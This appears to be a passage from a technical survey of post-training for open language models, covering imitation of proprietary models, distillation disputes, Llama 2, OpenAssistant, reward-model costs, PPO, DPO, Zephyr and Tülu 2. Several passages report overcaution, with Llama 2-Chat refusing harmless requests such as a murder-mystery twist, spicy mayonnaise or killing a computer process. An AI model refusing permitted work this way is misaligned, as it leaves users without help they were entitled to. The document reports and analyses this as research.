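The two tuned models allow a rare comparison of SFT and RLHF on the same base model. Their averages are almost identical, but Vicuna was more helpful and the RLHF model was safer. The larger Llama 2 Chat was sometimes too cautious, and refused, for example, to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. The models also differed in their training data, and Vicuna's came from ChatGPT, so the table cannot show whether the method or the data caused the difference.

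URIAL's examples were written in the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which also did the scoring, and this may have raised its scores. The open-weight models, including those with URIAL, remained weak at coding and mathematics, where Lin and colleagues thought tuning might still be necessary.

### The false promise of imitation

Alpaca and Vicuna had both seemed close to their teachers when people or GPT-4 compared their answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether models trained this way were also close in ability. They trained GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers to a broad range of requests, mostly from ShareGPT.

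At first the results looked excellent. About 70 crowd workers compared the models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. More imitation data did not raise these ratings much further, but a larger base model did.

But on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse, no matter how much data they were trained on. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. The "targeted" models were trained on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, rather than on the broad set.

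| Model | No tuning | Broad imitation | Targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The fall from 17 to 10 probably overstates how much the 7B model forgot. The test requires a short answer that exactly matches the reference, and broad imitation had taught the model to be conversational. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that this kind of mismatch caused the losses. The gain from targeted imitation may also come partly from learning the format, since 6,000 questions can cover few of the facts in the test. Even so, broad imitation clearly did not close the knowledge gap, although the crowd workers' ratings had seemed to show that there was none.

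The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the model with the most imitation data 81%, and ChatGPT answering a second time 83%. GPT-4 judged that 57% of the base model's answers had an authoritative tone, and this share rose to 99% after training on only 20 million tokens of imitation data. In one example, an imitation model explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms with the same kind of introduction, list and summary as ChatGPT, but nearly everything in its list was wrong.

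The models also learned some of ChatGPT's caution, and their continuations of RealToxicityPrompts became less toxic with more imitation data. Imitation thus let open developers cheaply copy behaviour that OpenAI had paid people to shape.

### Why style transfers more easily than knowledge

The SFT loss weights every token of an example equally, so the difference comes from how often each pattern appears in the training data and what the base model has already learned.

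Nearly every answer from ChatGPT has the same tone, and a large share have lists or closing summaries. Each such example pushes the weights in the same direction, and after a few thousand the model writes this way consistently. A particular fact, such as the capital of Tanzania, may occur once or not at all. The base model has also seen millions of lists in pretraining, so it only has to learn when to write one, but it must learn a missing fact from scratch. Gudibande and colleagues point out that an imitation set may be a thousandth of the size of the pretraining data, far too small to supply what a weaker base model lacks.

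Training a model on facts it hasn't learned can also do harm. Suppose an example gives the year a minor treaty was signed, which the base model hasn't learned. The loss falls if the model makes that year more probable, and would rise if it moved towards "I don't know". One example may not be enough for the model to memorise the year, but thousands of such examples train it to answer obscure questions precisely and confidently, so it will guess when it hasn't learned the answer. Gudibande and colleagues draw on a talk by OpenAI's John Schulman for this argument, and suggest that developers may even want to avoid imitating better models for this reason.

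Judges fail to notice this because checking an answer takes expertise or time, while its fluency and structure are visible at once. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', so replacing people with a model did not solve the problem. The same problem may affect the results of LIMA and URIAL, whose main evidence was ratings of this kind.

### Reasoning traces and much larger sets

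Later work shows that both the hypothesis and the verdict on imitation were too broad. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) measured Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on standard benchmarks as the number of SFT examples grew. A handful of examples was enough to set the style, but accuracy in mathematics and on multi-step questions kept rising along a power law, a curve that flattens gradually without reaching a ceiling. The paper calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". LIMA's scores probably plateaued because ChatGPT graded answers for general helpfulness, not for correctness on hard problems.

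From 2025, developers also trained models to imitate reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. Traces from strong reasoning models can run to thousands of tokens. According to *NaturalThoughts* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller Llama and Qwen models by SFT alone on 800,000 unpublished examples. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) developed open recipes for such data in *OpenThoughts*.

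The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how these datasets grew. The first OpenThoughts set had 114,000 examples. The second had a million, and OpenThinker2-32B, an open model trained on it, matched DeepSeek's distilled 32B model on AIME, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. AIME is scored only on the final number, so these models had learned more than an authoritative tone. The third set had 1.2 million examples, 850,000 of them in mathematics, and its design was based on more than 1,000 controlled experiments. The later open recipe Rufus-Air uses about nine million examples in its SFT stage.

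A reasoning trace probably transfers ability better than a finished answer because it shows the method. Steps such as splitting a problem into cases or checking a result recur in thousands of examples, much as list formatting did in ChatGPT's answers, so training reinforces them. The form of the reasoning also seems to matter. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) cites an experiment in which student models learned more from synthetic examples in one uniform style than from the complex reasoning of a stronger teacher.

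The student models in *NaturalThoughts*, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, were also far better than the LLaMA of 2023, and Gudibande and colleagues had named better base models as the most promising route to improvement. SFT on traces may therefore work partly by drawing out abilities learned in pretraining, which would make the superficial alignment hypothesis partly true. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) takes a similar view, based on tests of the small OLMo 2 1B in which a minimal SFT stage taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

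The 2023 verdict still holds for the case that Gudibande and colleagues tested, in which a base model much weaker than its teacher was trained on a modest set of general chat answers. Better data also doesn't stop a student from picking up its teacher's manner along with its abilities. In *Imprinting* (2026), students learned from correct answers to ordinary tasks, written by teachers that weighed safety against pragmatism differently. The students became more capable, but their behaviour also shifted, even when teacher and student came from different model families.

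### Terms of use and disputes over distillation

OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from using text-davinci-003 to develop models that compete with the company. Taori and colleagues gave this as one reason for limiting Alpaca to academic research, along with LLaMA's non-commercial licence and the lack of adequate safety measures. LMSYS likewise restricted its demo to non-commercial use and did not plan to release the conversations. It was less clear how far OpenAI's terms could bind researchers who collected ChatGPT's answers from ShareGPT, since they could do so without ever using OpenAI's API.

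By 2026 the disputes involved much more data. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of violating its terms of service by using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic accepted that distillation is a legitimate method that labs routinely use on their own models. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting another 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

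The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI repeated the charge in September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies, accused them of extracting billions of tokens in breach of the providers' terms, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They advised American developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation.

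The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 and V3 first appeared, so DeepSeek could only have used it for later versions.

American policy on the underlying principle is also inconsistent. Eight days before the agencies' advisory, the Justice Department told a court that training on copyrighted text is fair use, as Klaassen (2026) notes in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*. By mid-October, the government had neither placed the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), an article in the newsletter China Tech Bite. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

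For now, the restrictions depend mainly on the providers' terms and on technical defences. Fake accounts may be fairly easy to block, but *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying other people's conversations as much harder to stop. Such purchases are a commercial version of what Vicuna's developers did with conversations from ShareGPT.

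Open developers can avoid the providers' terms by choosing a teacher with open weights and a permissive licence. The third OpenThoughts set, for example, uses traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The origin of the teacher's own training data may still be disputed. *NaturalThoughts* drew its traces from DeepSeek-R1, and the US agencies allege that R1 was trained on the outputs of American models.

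## Llama 2 and OpenAssistant: the cost of preferences and of reinforcement learning

Alpaca, Vicuna and LIMA used no preference data, but two other 2023 projects collected it from people. Meta bought more than a million comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat and released the model without them. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, gathered a smaller collection without paying its contributors and released all of it. Meta's researchers came to favour RLHF over more SFT, while OpenAssistant's gains from RLHF were uneven, probably in part because its volunteers had compared text that was poorly suited to RLHF.

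### Llama 2: comparisons in weekly batches

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that Meta began with public instruction data but found much of it too uniform and too low in quality for dialogue. Results improved when Meta set aside millions of these examples and instead used several thousand from paid annotators. Meta stopped collecting annotations at 27,540. In a check of 180 examples, the SFT model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so Meta shifted its annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them.

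For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and marked the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. To make the answers more varied, Meta generated them with different versions of the model and different amounts of randomness. Meta collected judgements of helpfulness and safety separately and trained a reward model for each, because a single model would have had to reward both answering and refusing. Meta left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

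Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. As the batches came in, Meta improved its reward models, trained a better chat model and used that model to generate answers for later comparisons. It produced five RLHF versions this way.

Many of the Llama 2 researchers at first preferred supervised data, which gives a training signal at every token, and considered reinforcement learning unstable. They give two main reasons for changing their minds. First, annotators' writing varies in quality, and SFT teaches the model to imitate the bad answers along with the good, whereas annotators arguably differ less when they compare answers. Second, SFT is limited by what the best annotators can write, but people can judge text that they could not have written themselves. Touvron and colleagues call reinforcement learning highly effective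 for its cost and time, but they did not test what the same money would have achieved if spent on more written answers.

Much of the RLHF in Llama 2 was also close to SFT. Meta used only rejection sampling until the fourth version, and then added PPO. In rejection sampling, the 70B model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best one, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. On Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat had overtaken ChatGPT by the third version. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that these reward models may favour Llama 2-Chat, but the gains before PPO suggest that the preference comparisons contributed more than PPO did. Rejection sampling resembles the experiment missing from InstructGPT, in which a model would imitate only the highest-ranked answers.

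Rejection sampling made the third version worse at writing rhymes, which Meta fixed by bringing back the best answers from earlier versions. The smaller chat models learned from the 70B model's winning answers, so their training included distillation from a larger model.

In Meta's human evaluation, the 70B chat model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so the two were about level. The prompts included no coding or reasoning. The 34B version won more than 75% of comparisons with Vicuna 33B, an SFT model, but the two had different base models and data. Tuning raised the 70B model's score on TruthfulQA from 50% to 64% and cut its toxic answers on ToxiGen from 25% to almost none. These figures combine the effects of SFT and RLHF.

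The model was also overly cautious in Meta's own tests, where it refused up to 27% of borderline requests, as Lambert noted in the newsletter Interconnects in July 2023. Users found that it would not explain how to make spicy mayonnaise or "kill" a computer process.

Meta released the weights of the 7B, 13B and 70B models under a licence that allowed commercial use except by companies with 700 million or more monthly users. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, saw no sign that Meta would release the preference comparisons or the reward models, so outsiders could use the RLHF-trained models but could not reproduce the training.

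### OpenAssistant: rankings from volunteers

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, replied as the assistant, and rated and ranked each other's replies. Points and leaderboards rewarded good contributions. The volunteers produced 461,292 quality ratings and 161,443 messages in 35 languages. About 11,000 of the conversations were complete, and most of these had several competing replies to the same message.

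The ranking guidelines put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. Rankers were supposed to place a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct answer but above a wrong one, and to ignore length. This is a stricter standard of honesty than voters on Chatbot Arena seem to apply.

At least three volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. The method accepts the strongest preferences first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. If two volunteers rank three replies in the order A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, then all three place A and B above C, and two place A above B, so the merged order is A, B, C.

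The volunteers were unrepresentative of users. In a survey with 270 responses, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26. A few people also contributed a large share of the data. Some contributors broke the rules by pasting in answers from ChatGPT, and the organisers banned those they caught.

Kilcher and colleagues used the data to train SFT models, reward models and PPO models. PPO raised the 30B LLaMA model's rating from 979 to 1068 in a contest judged by other language models. With that gap, the PPO model should win about 63% of its comparisons with the SFT model. But its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 20% to 15%, and its results on two other sets of benchmarks hardly changed.

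OpenAI had seen larger and more consistent gains, and Kilcher and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from whose answers were ranked. OpenAI's labellers ranked answers from its models, while OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies that people had written, because the project already needed those rankings for quality control. OpenAssistant's reward model therefore learned to tell good human writing from bad, but PPO used it to score answers from a language model, which makes different mistakes. The researchers planned to test this explanation by collecting rankings of their own models' answers.

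OpenAssistant released its data, code and models. It recommended the models for academic research only, because they might still behave unsafely.

### What the comparisons cost

In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025), Lambert roughly estimated the total cost of post-training, meaning all training after the base model. The estimates are far below $1 million for the first LLaMA, which had only instruction tuning, $10–20 million for Llama 2 and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1. Lambert made them from outside Meta, based mainly on staff numbers and data prices. Lambert's estimate for Tülu 3 is more than $1 million, although its developers bought no human data.

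According to Interconnects, a human comparison costs about $5 to $20. At those prices, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost $7 million to $28 million, and the upper figure is more than Lambert's estimate for all of Llama 2's post-training. In 2023, Lambert had estimated in Interconnects that the comparisons cost about $8 million, or $5.60 each. If these estimates are right, Meta probably paid near the bottom of the range.

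Smaller buyers face other difficulties. Lambert says a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. At the same prices, that would buy 25,000 to 100,000 comparisons. Vendors favour large or famous customers, and buyers often have to discard much of the early data while they and the vendor work out the instructions. Default contract terms also often prohibit the buyer from publishing the data, which a fully open project needs to do.

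A judgement from a model costs less than one cent, so many open developers turned to AI feedback. They often combined it with DPO, which also let them avoid the reward model and PPO.

### Comparisons that go stale and judges who disagree

Developers can reuse a written example answer with their next base model, but comparisons between answers lose value as the model changes. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the assistant's answers differ from those it was trained on, so they collected new comparisons from the latest model before each round of tuning.

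Lambert explains that this schedule requires the buyer to have its training and evaluation software ready before the first batch arrives. Otherwise, the data goes stale while the engineers finish the software. Vendors also plan their workforces weeks ahead, so the buyer can't always postpone collection until its model is ready.

Older comparisons of other models' answers still have some value. Meta trained its first reward models on public datasets and kept that data in its training mix because it did no measurable harm. But it was a poor substitute for Meta's own data. Meta's reward model agreed with annotators on 63% of Meta's held-out helpfulness comparisons, compared with 59% for GPT-4 and 54% for OpenAssistant's reward model. OpenAssistant's reward model was also built on a much smaller language model, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

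Even 63% is not much better than the 50% expected from chance. The figure was 81% when annotators had marked one answer as significantly better and 55% when they saw almost no difference. People also disagreed with each other. In Meta's human evaluation, agreement among three annotators ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. As Llama 2-Chat improved, more comparisons were near-ties, so each new comparison probably improved the reward model less.

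Meta made some use of the differences in strength. It changed the reward model's loss to

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

where the margin m is larger for clearer preferences. In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, the chosen answer must score 3 points higher just to bring the loss down to 0.69, the value that a tie gives with no margin. The change helped slightly on clear pairs, where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, but the average barely moved. OpenAssistant's merged rankings kept only the order of the replies, so a narrow majority counted as much as a unanimous vote.

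Imperfect reward models may also explain Llama 2-Chat's needless refusals. Lambert suggested in Interconnects that Meta may have trained against them for too long.

### Public human preference data

Developers who could not buy comparisons had a few public collections to choose from. The table shows how many comparisons Touvron and colleagues took from each of the main collections of human preferences.

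| Dataset | What people judged | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF, helpful part | Model answers in conversation | 122,387 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF, harmless part | Model answers to provocative prompts | 43,966 |
| OpenAI summaries | Summaries of Reddit posts | 176,625 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | Model answers based on web searches | 13,333 |
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | Replies on Reddit | 74,882 |
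| Stack Exchange | Answers to users' questions | 1,038,480 |

The largest of these by far consists of votes on a question-and-answer site. SHP also contains only human-written text, as *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) points out. Both therefore have the same weakness as OpenAssistant's rankings. Fewer than 170,000 of the comparisons concern conversations with an assistant, about an eighth as many as Meta collected for itself.

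Human preference data released later includes Chatbot Arena votes and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Lambert considers the HelpSteer sets the largest recent human preference data released for models, but writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. OpenAssistant seems to be an earlier exception, though its rankings were not of model answers.

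Public data can still improve an assistant. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B on about 200,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and OpenAssistant. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model over the SFT model 63.5% of the time and the DPO model over it 60.1% of the time. The test used only 160 prompts and had a standard error of 3.8 points, so it could not establish whether PPO was better than DPO.

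### Memory for four models

Reinforcement learning also needs much more hardware than SFT. During training, each parameter typically takes 16 bytes of GPU memory: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (which shows how to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that smooth the updates. A frozen parameter, which training does not change, takes only 2 bytes.

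SFT trains one model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this requires 7 billion × 16 bytes, or 112 GB. PPO uses four models:

- the policy, which is the assistant in training
- a value model, which predicts the reward to expect from an unfinished answer, so that PPO can tell whether the result was better or worse than expected
- a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model, for the KL penalty
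- a frozen reward model

The table gives the memory in gigabytes if all four models have 7 billion parameters each. The last column shows GRPO, a newer algorithm that does not use a value model.

| Model | SFT | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| Value model | – | 112 | – |
| Reference model | – | 14 | 14 |
| Reward model | – | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 112 | 252 | 140 |

An A100, the standard data-centre GPU of the time, has at most 80 GB. SFT therefore needs at least two and PPO at least four, before counting activations (the intermediate results of each computation) and the memory for generating answers. A 70B model needs ten times as much memory.

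GRPO replaces the value model with an average. The assistant writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's mean. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, so training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. But the assistant has to generate more answers per prompt. When a program can check the answers, the reward model is unnecessary too, and the total drops to 126 GB.

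Low-rank adapters (LoRA) save more memory by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million parameters, while a rank-16 adapter consists of two thin matrices with 131,000 parameters in total, or 0.8% as many. If the adapters come to 1% of a 7B model, SFT needs 14 GB for the frozen weights and about 1 GB for the adapters. PPO needs about 44 GB, because the policy with its adapters switched off can also serve as the reference model. Hu and colleagues caution that LoRA can reduce performance.

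In Interconnects in July 2023, Lambert cited a claim that a user could fine-tune Llama 2 7B on a free Google GPU, but he expected RLHF to need much more memory. Software has since reduced the requirement, for example by moving the optimiser's running averages from the GPU to the computer's main memory. Hu and colleagues list PPO on a 7B model as possible with four RTX 4090 gaming cards, which have 96 GB of memory in total.

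With hosted training services, the memory requirement remains, but the provider owns the GPUs and the customer pays to use them. With LoRA, a provider can keep one frozen copy of a popular base model in memory and train separate adapters for many customers. This spreads the cost of the base model, which takes up the most memory, across those customers.

### Unstable training, immature software and scarce expertise

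OpenAssistant trained its PPO models with trlX, an open library then at version 0.6. Several early libraries, including DeepSpeed-Chat, placed all four of PPO's models on the same GPUs, which left little memory for generating answers. This was a serious handicap because generation takes most of PPO's training time, about 80% for Llama 2 7B according to Hu and colleagues. Generation is slow because the model must write each answer one token at a time, whereas in SFT it can process all the tokens of a known answer at once.

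The OpenRLHF library spreads the models across different GPUs and uses specialised software for generation. In its developers' test on 32 GPUs, a PPO pass over 1,024 prompts with a 70B model took 75 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for DeepSpeed-Chat, which had bugs they needed to fix before making the comparison. Meta also had trouble with generation, which was about 20 times slower than it should have been until its engineers reorganised how the GPUs stored the weights. After that, each PPO step on the 70B model took about five and a half minutes, so a run of 200 to 400 steps took 18 to 37 hours.

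PPO can also fail in ways that SFT does not. Hu and colleagues list 11 measures to keep it stable. For example, they start the value model from the reward model's weights, freeze the policy at first so that the value model can catch up, and rescale the rewards. In their Llama 2 7B run, the value model's learning rate was 18 times the policy's. A newcomer would have had to find such settings by trial and error or collect them from scattered papers and blog posts.

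In 2023, Lambert estimated in Interconnects that one to three people could produce a good instruction-tuned model, while RLHF like Meta's might need at least six to ten, partly to deal with data vendors. Interconnects later estimated that about 200 people worked on post-training for Llama 3.1. Seventeen months after ChatGPT's release, its fine-tuning still had no fully open replication, according to Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*. Much of the missing knowledge has since become public through open recipes such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

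### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with an annotation budget has to decide how to split it between example answers and comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues tested different splits on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. They trained models for each task separately, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. They spent 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget on example answers for SFT, and the rest on comparisons for DPO. The study took more than 1,000 training runs, all with LoRA.

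SFT alone did best only below about 1,000 examples, and adding comparisons helped most clearly above 10,000. KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad, showed a similar pattern. In mathematics, however, even the best mixture improved only modestly on SFT alone.

These results are based on equal prices for an example answer and a comparison. With GPT-4o as the annotator, Raghavendra and colleagues paid 0.23 cents for an answer and 0.11 cents for a comparison. For human work, they cite earlier estimates of 50 cents to a dollar for an answer and 67 cents for a comparison. They recalculated the results for mathematics and instruction following with price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. After some SFT, comparisons were still the better purchase at most of these ratios. SFT was better when the budget was small or when answers were much cheaper than comparisons.

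Lambert's price of $5 to $20 per comparison would put developers in that last situation if example answers still cost a dollar. But Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts and held conversations of about four turns, and good example answers for such conversations would also cost much more than a dollar.

At the lower prices, 1,000 human examples cost at most about $1,000, so a developer with one narrow task can cheaply reach the point where comparisons become worthwhile. A general assistant needs data for many tasks, and the study did not test how the budget should grow with the number of tasks. It also used fixed sets of comparisons and no reward model or PPO, so its prices leave out the cost of fresh data, extra GPUs and the engineers to run them.

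## Zephyr: preference tuning with machine judgements and no reward model

In late 2023, an open developer who wanted preference tuning still had to pay for comparisons and get PPO to work. The AI company Hugging Face avoided both problems with its chat model Zephyr-7B by using GPT-4 to judge answers and DPO to train the model directly on the resulting pairs. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues report in *Zephyr* (2023) that training typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

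### How DPO removes the reward model

For a reward r and a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal assistant gives each answer the probability p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). PPO starts with a reward and searches for this assistant. Rafailov and colleagues worked in the other direction, from an assistant to the reward that would make it ideal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

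Apart from the last term, an answer's reward depends on how much more probability the assistant gives it than the SFT model did. Nobody can compute the last term, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(p*(A | x) / p₀(A | x)) − β log(p*(B | x) / p₀(B | x)))

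The assistant's own probabilities now predict the judge's choice, so developers can fit the assistant to comparisons just as they would fit a reward model. With p as the assistant in training, the loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ(β log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − β log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)))

In the earlier example of a prompt with two possible answers, the SFT model gave each a probability of 50% and β was 0.5. Before training, p equals p₀, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the chosen answer to 88% and lowers the rejected one to 12%, the difference inside σ is 0.5 × log(0.88/0.12), or about 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. With rewards of 1 and 0, the RLHF optimum in that example was also 88%.

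If judges picked the chosen answer 73% of the time, the average loss would be lowest at this point. But most datasets have only one label per pair, so the loss keeps falling as the assistant favours the chosen answer more strongly, reaching 0.10 when that answer's probability is 99%. Zephyr ranked all its training pairs correctly after one pass through the data, a clear sign of overfitting, although its chat scores kept improving for two more passes.

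Each training step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the step is larger when the assistant ranks the pair wrongly. In the example, the step's weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 once the difference reaches 1. It would be 0.73 if the difference were 1 in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

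For a 7B model, DPO needs 112 GB of memory for the assistant and 14 GB for the frozen SFT model. The total of 126 GB is half of PPO's 252 GB. Since the SFT model and the pairs never change, developers can compute p₀ for every answer in advance, which reduces the memory to 112 GB, the same as SFT. DPO also skips the slowest part of PPO, which is generating text with the assistant during training.

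### UltraFeedback

Zephyr's comparisons came from a public dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *UltraFeedback* (2023). They took 63,967 prompts from six public collections and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool ranged from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard to much weaker models such as Alpaca 7B and Pythia 12B. It included several sizes of the same model family so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers.

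The researchers then gave GPT-4 all four answers together. It scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written scale, and gave a reason for each score. Tunstall and colleagues averaged the four scores and used the answer with the highest average as the chosen one. They picked the rejected answer at random from the other three instead of always taking the worst, which made the pairs more varied and harder to learn.

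At $5 to $20 per comparison, human judgements for the same prompts would have cost between $320,000 and $1.3 million.

### Zephyr's scores after each stage

Tunstall and colleagues started from the base model Mistral 7B. For SFT they used about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, filtered from a larger set because a model trained on the full set would preface answers with "I don't have personal experiences" even when the user asked how to clean a car.

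The Zephyr team compared several versions of the model on two tests judged by GPT-4. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of text-davinci-003.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
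| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |
| Final Zephyr (SFT, then three passes of DPO) | 7.34 | 90.6 |

Without SFT, the model struggled to learn the format of a conversation. It would answer a question and then output a string of the markers that separate speakers.

The third and fourth rows come close to the controlled test that InstructGPT lacked. Both versions started from the same SFT model and made one pass through the same prompts and chosen answers, but only DPO used the rejected answers. Imitating the chosen answers made the model worse on both tests, probably because each was only the best of four, and sometimes all four came from mediocre models. SFT copies such an answer, including its faults, while DPO learns from how it differs from a worse one. The comparison is imperfect because SFT's learning rate was 40 times as high as DPO's, which may have disturbed the model more.

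The gain from DPO over the first SFT stage is less certain. One pass added 0.36 points on MT-Bench, but its gain of 0.4 points on AlpacaEval was well within the margin of error of about 1.2. The improvement is clear on both tests only after three passes.

Zephyr also beat Llama 2-Chat 70B on MT-Bench, by 7.34 to 6.86. The two had different base models and training data, so this is weak evidence about whether DPO works better than RLHF. Zephyr remained much weaker than proprietary models in mathematics and coding.

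### Tülu 2: the same recipe at 70 billion parameters

Tunstall and colleagues did not know whether their method would work on much larger models. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI tested this with Tülu 2, a family of SFT models based on Llama 2. They applied DPO with Zephyr's settings and UltraFeedback, and training was stable at every size. The table shows scores before and after DPO. MMLU tests general knowledge, TydiQA asks questions in several languages, and ToxiGen measures the percentage of toxic answers.

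| Size | AlpacaEval | MMLU | TydiQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9 → 85.1 | 50.4 → 50.7 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 7.0 → 0.5 |
| 13B | 78.9 → 89.5 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 1.7 → 1.1 |
| 70B | 86.6 → 95.1 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 0.5 → 0.2 |

GPT-4 judged the answers more favourably after DPO, but the training added no measurable knowledge. The lower TydiQA score may reflect a loss of multilingual ability. Part of the drop may also come from the scoring, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and so penalises wordier answers.

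Zephyr gave toxic answers to 64% of the ToxiGen prompts, compared with 0.5% for the 7B Tülu 2 model with DPO. Both were trained on UltraFeedback with nearly the same DPO settings, so the difference must come mostly from the base model and the SFT data. Cui and colleagues had not deliberately included safety conversations in UltraFeedback, and Tunstall and colleagues did not address safety. When they asked Zephyr for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer.

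The 70B run took about seven days on a 512-core TPUv3, a cluster of Google's AI chips. A year later, according to *Tulu 3* (2024), DPO on a 70B model took 19 hours on 64 H100 GPUs, and DPO on an 8B model took 10 hours on eight H100s.

### DPO against PPO

DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, but DPO learns only from a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO generates new answers during training. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this difference matters. They trained the 13B Tülu 2 SFT model with each method on the same five datasets, each cut to about 61,000 pairs except Chatbot Arena, which was cut to 20,000. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, and the SFT model scored 56.8 before this training.

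| Preference data | Who judged | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Visitors to the site | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Stack Exchange | Voters on the site | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid annotators | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | A model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

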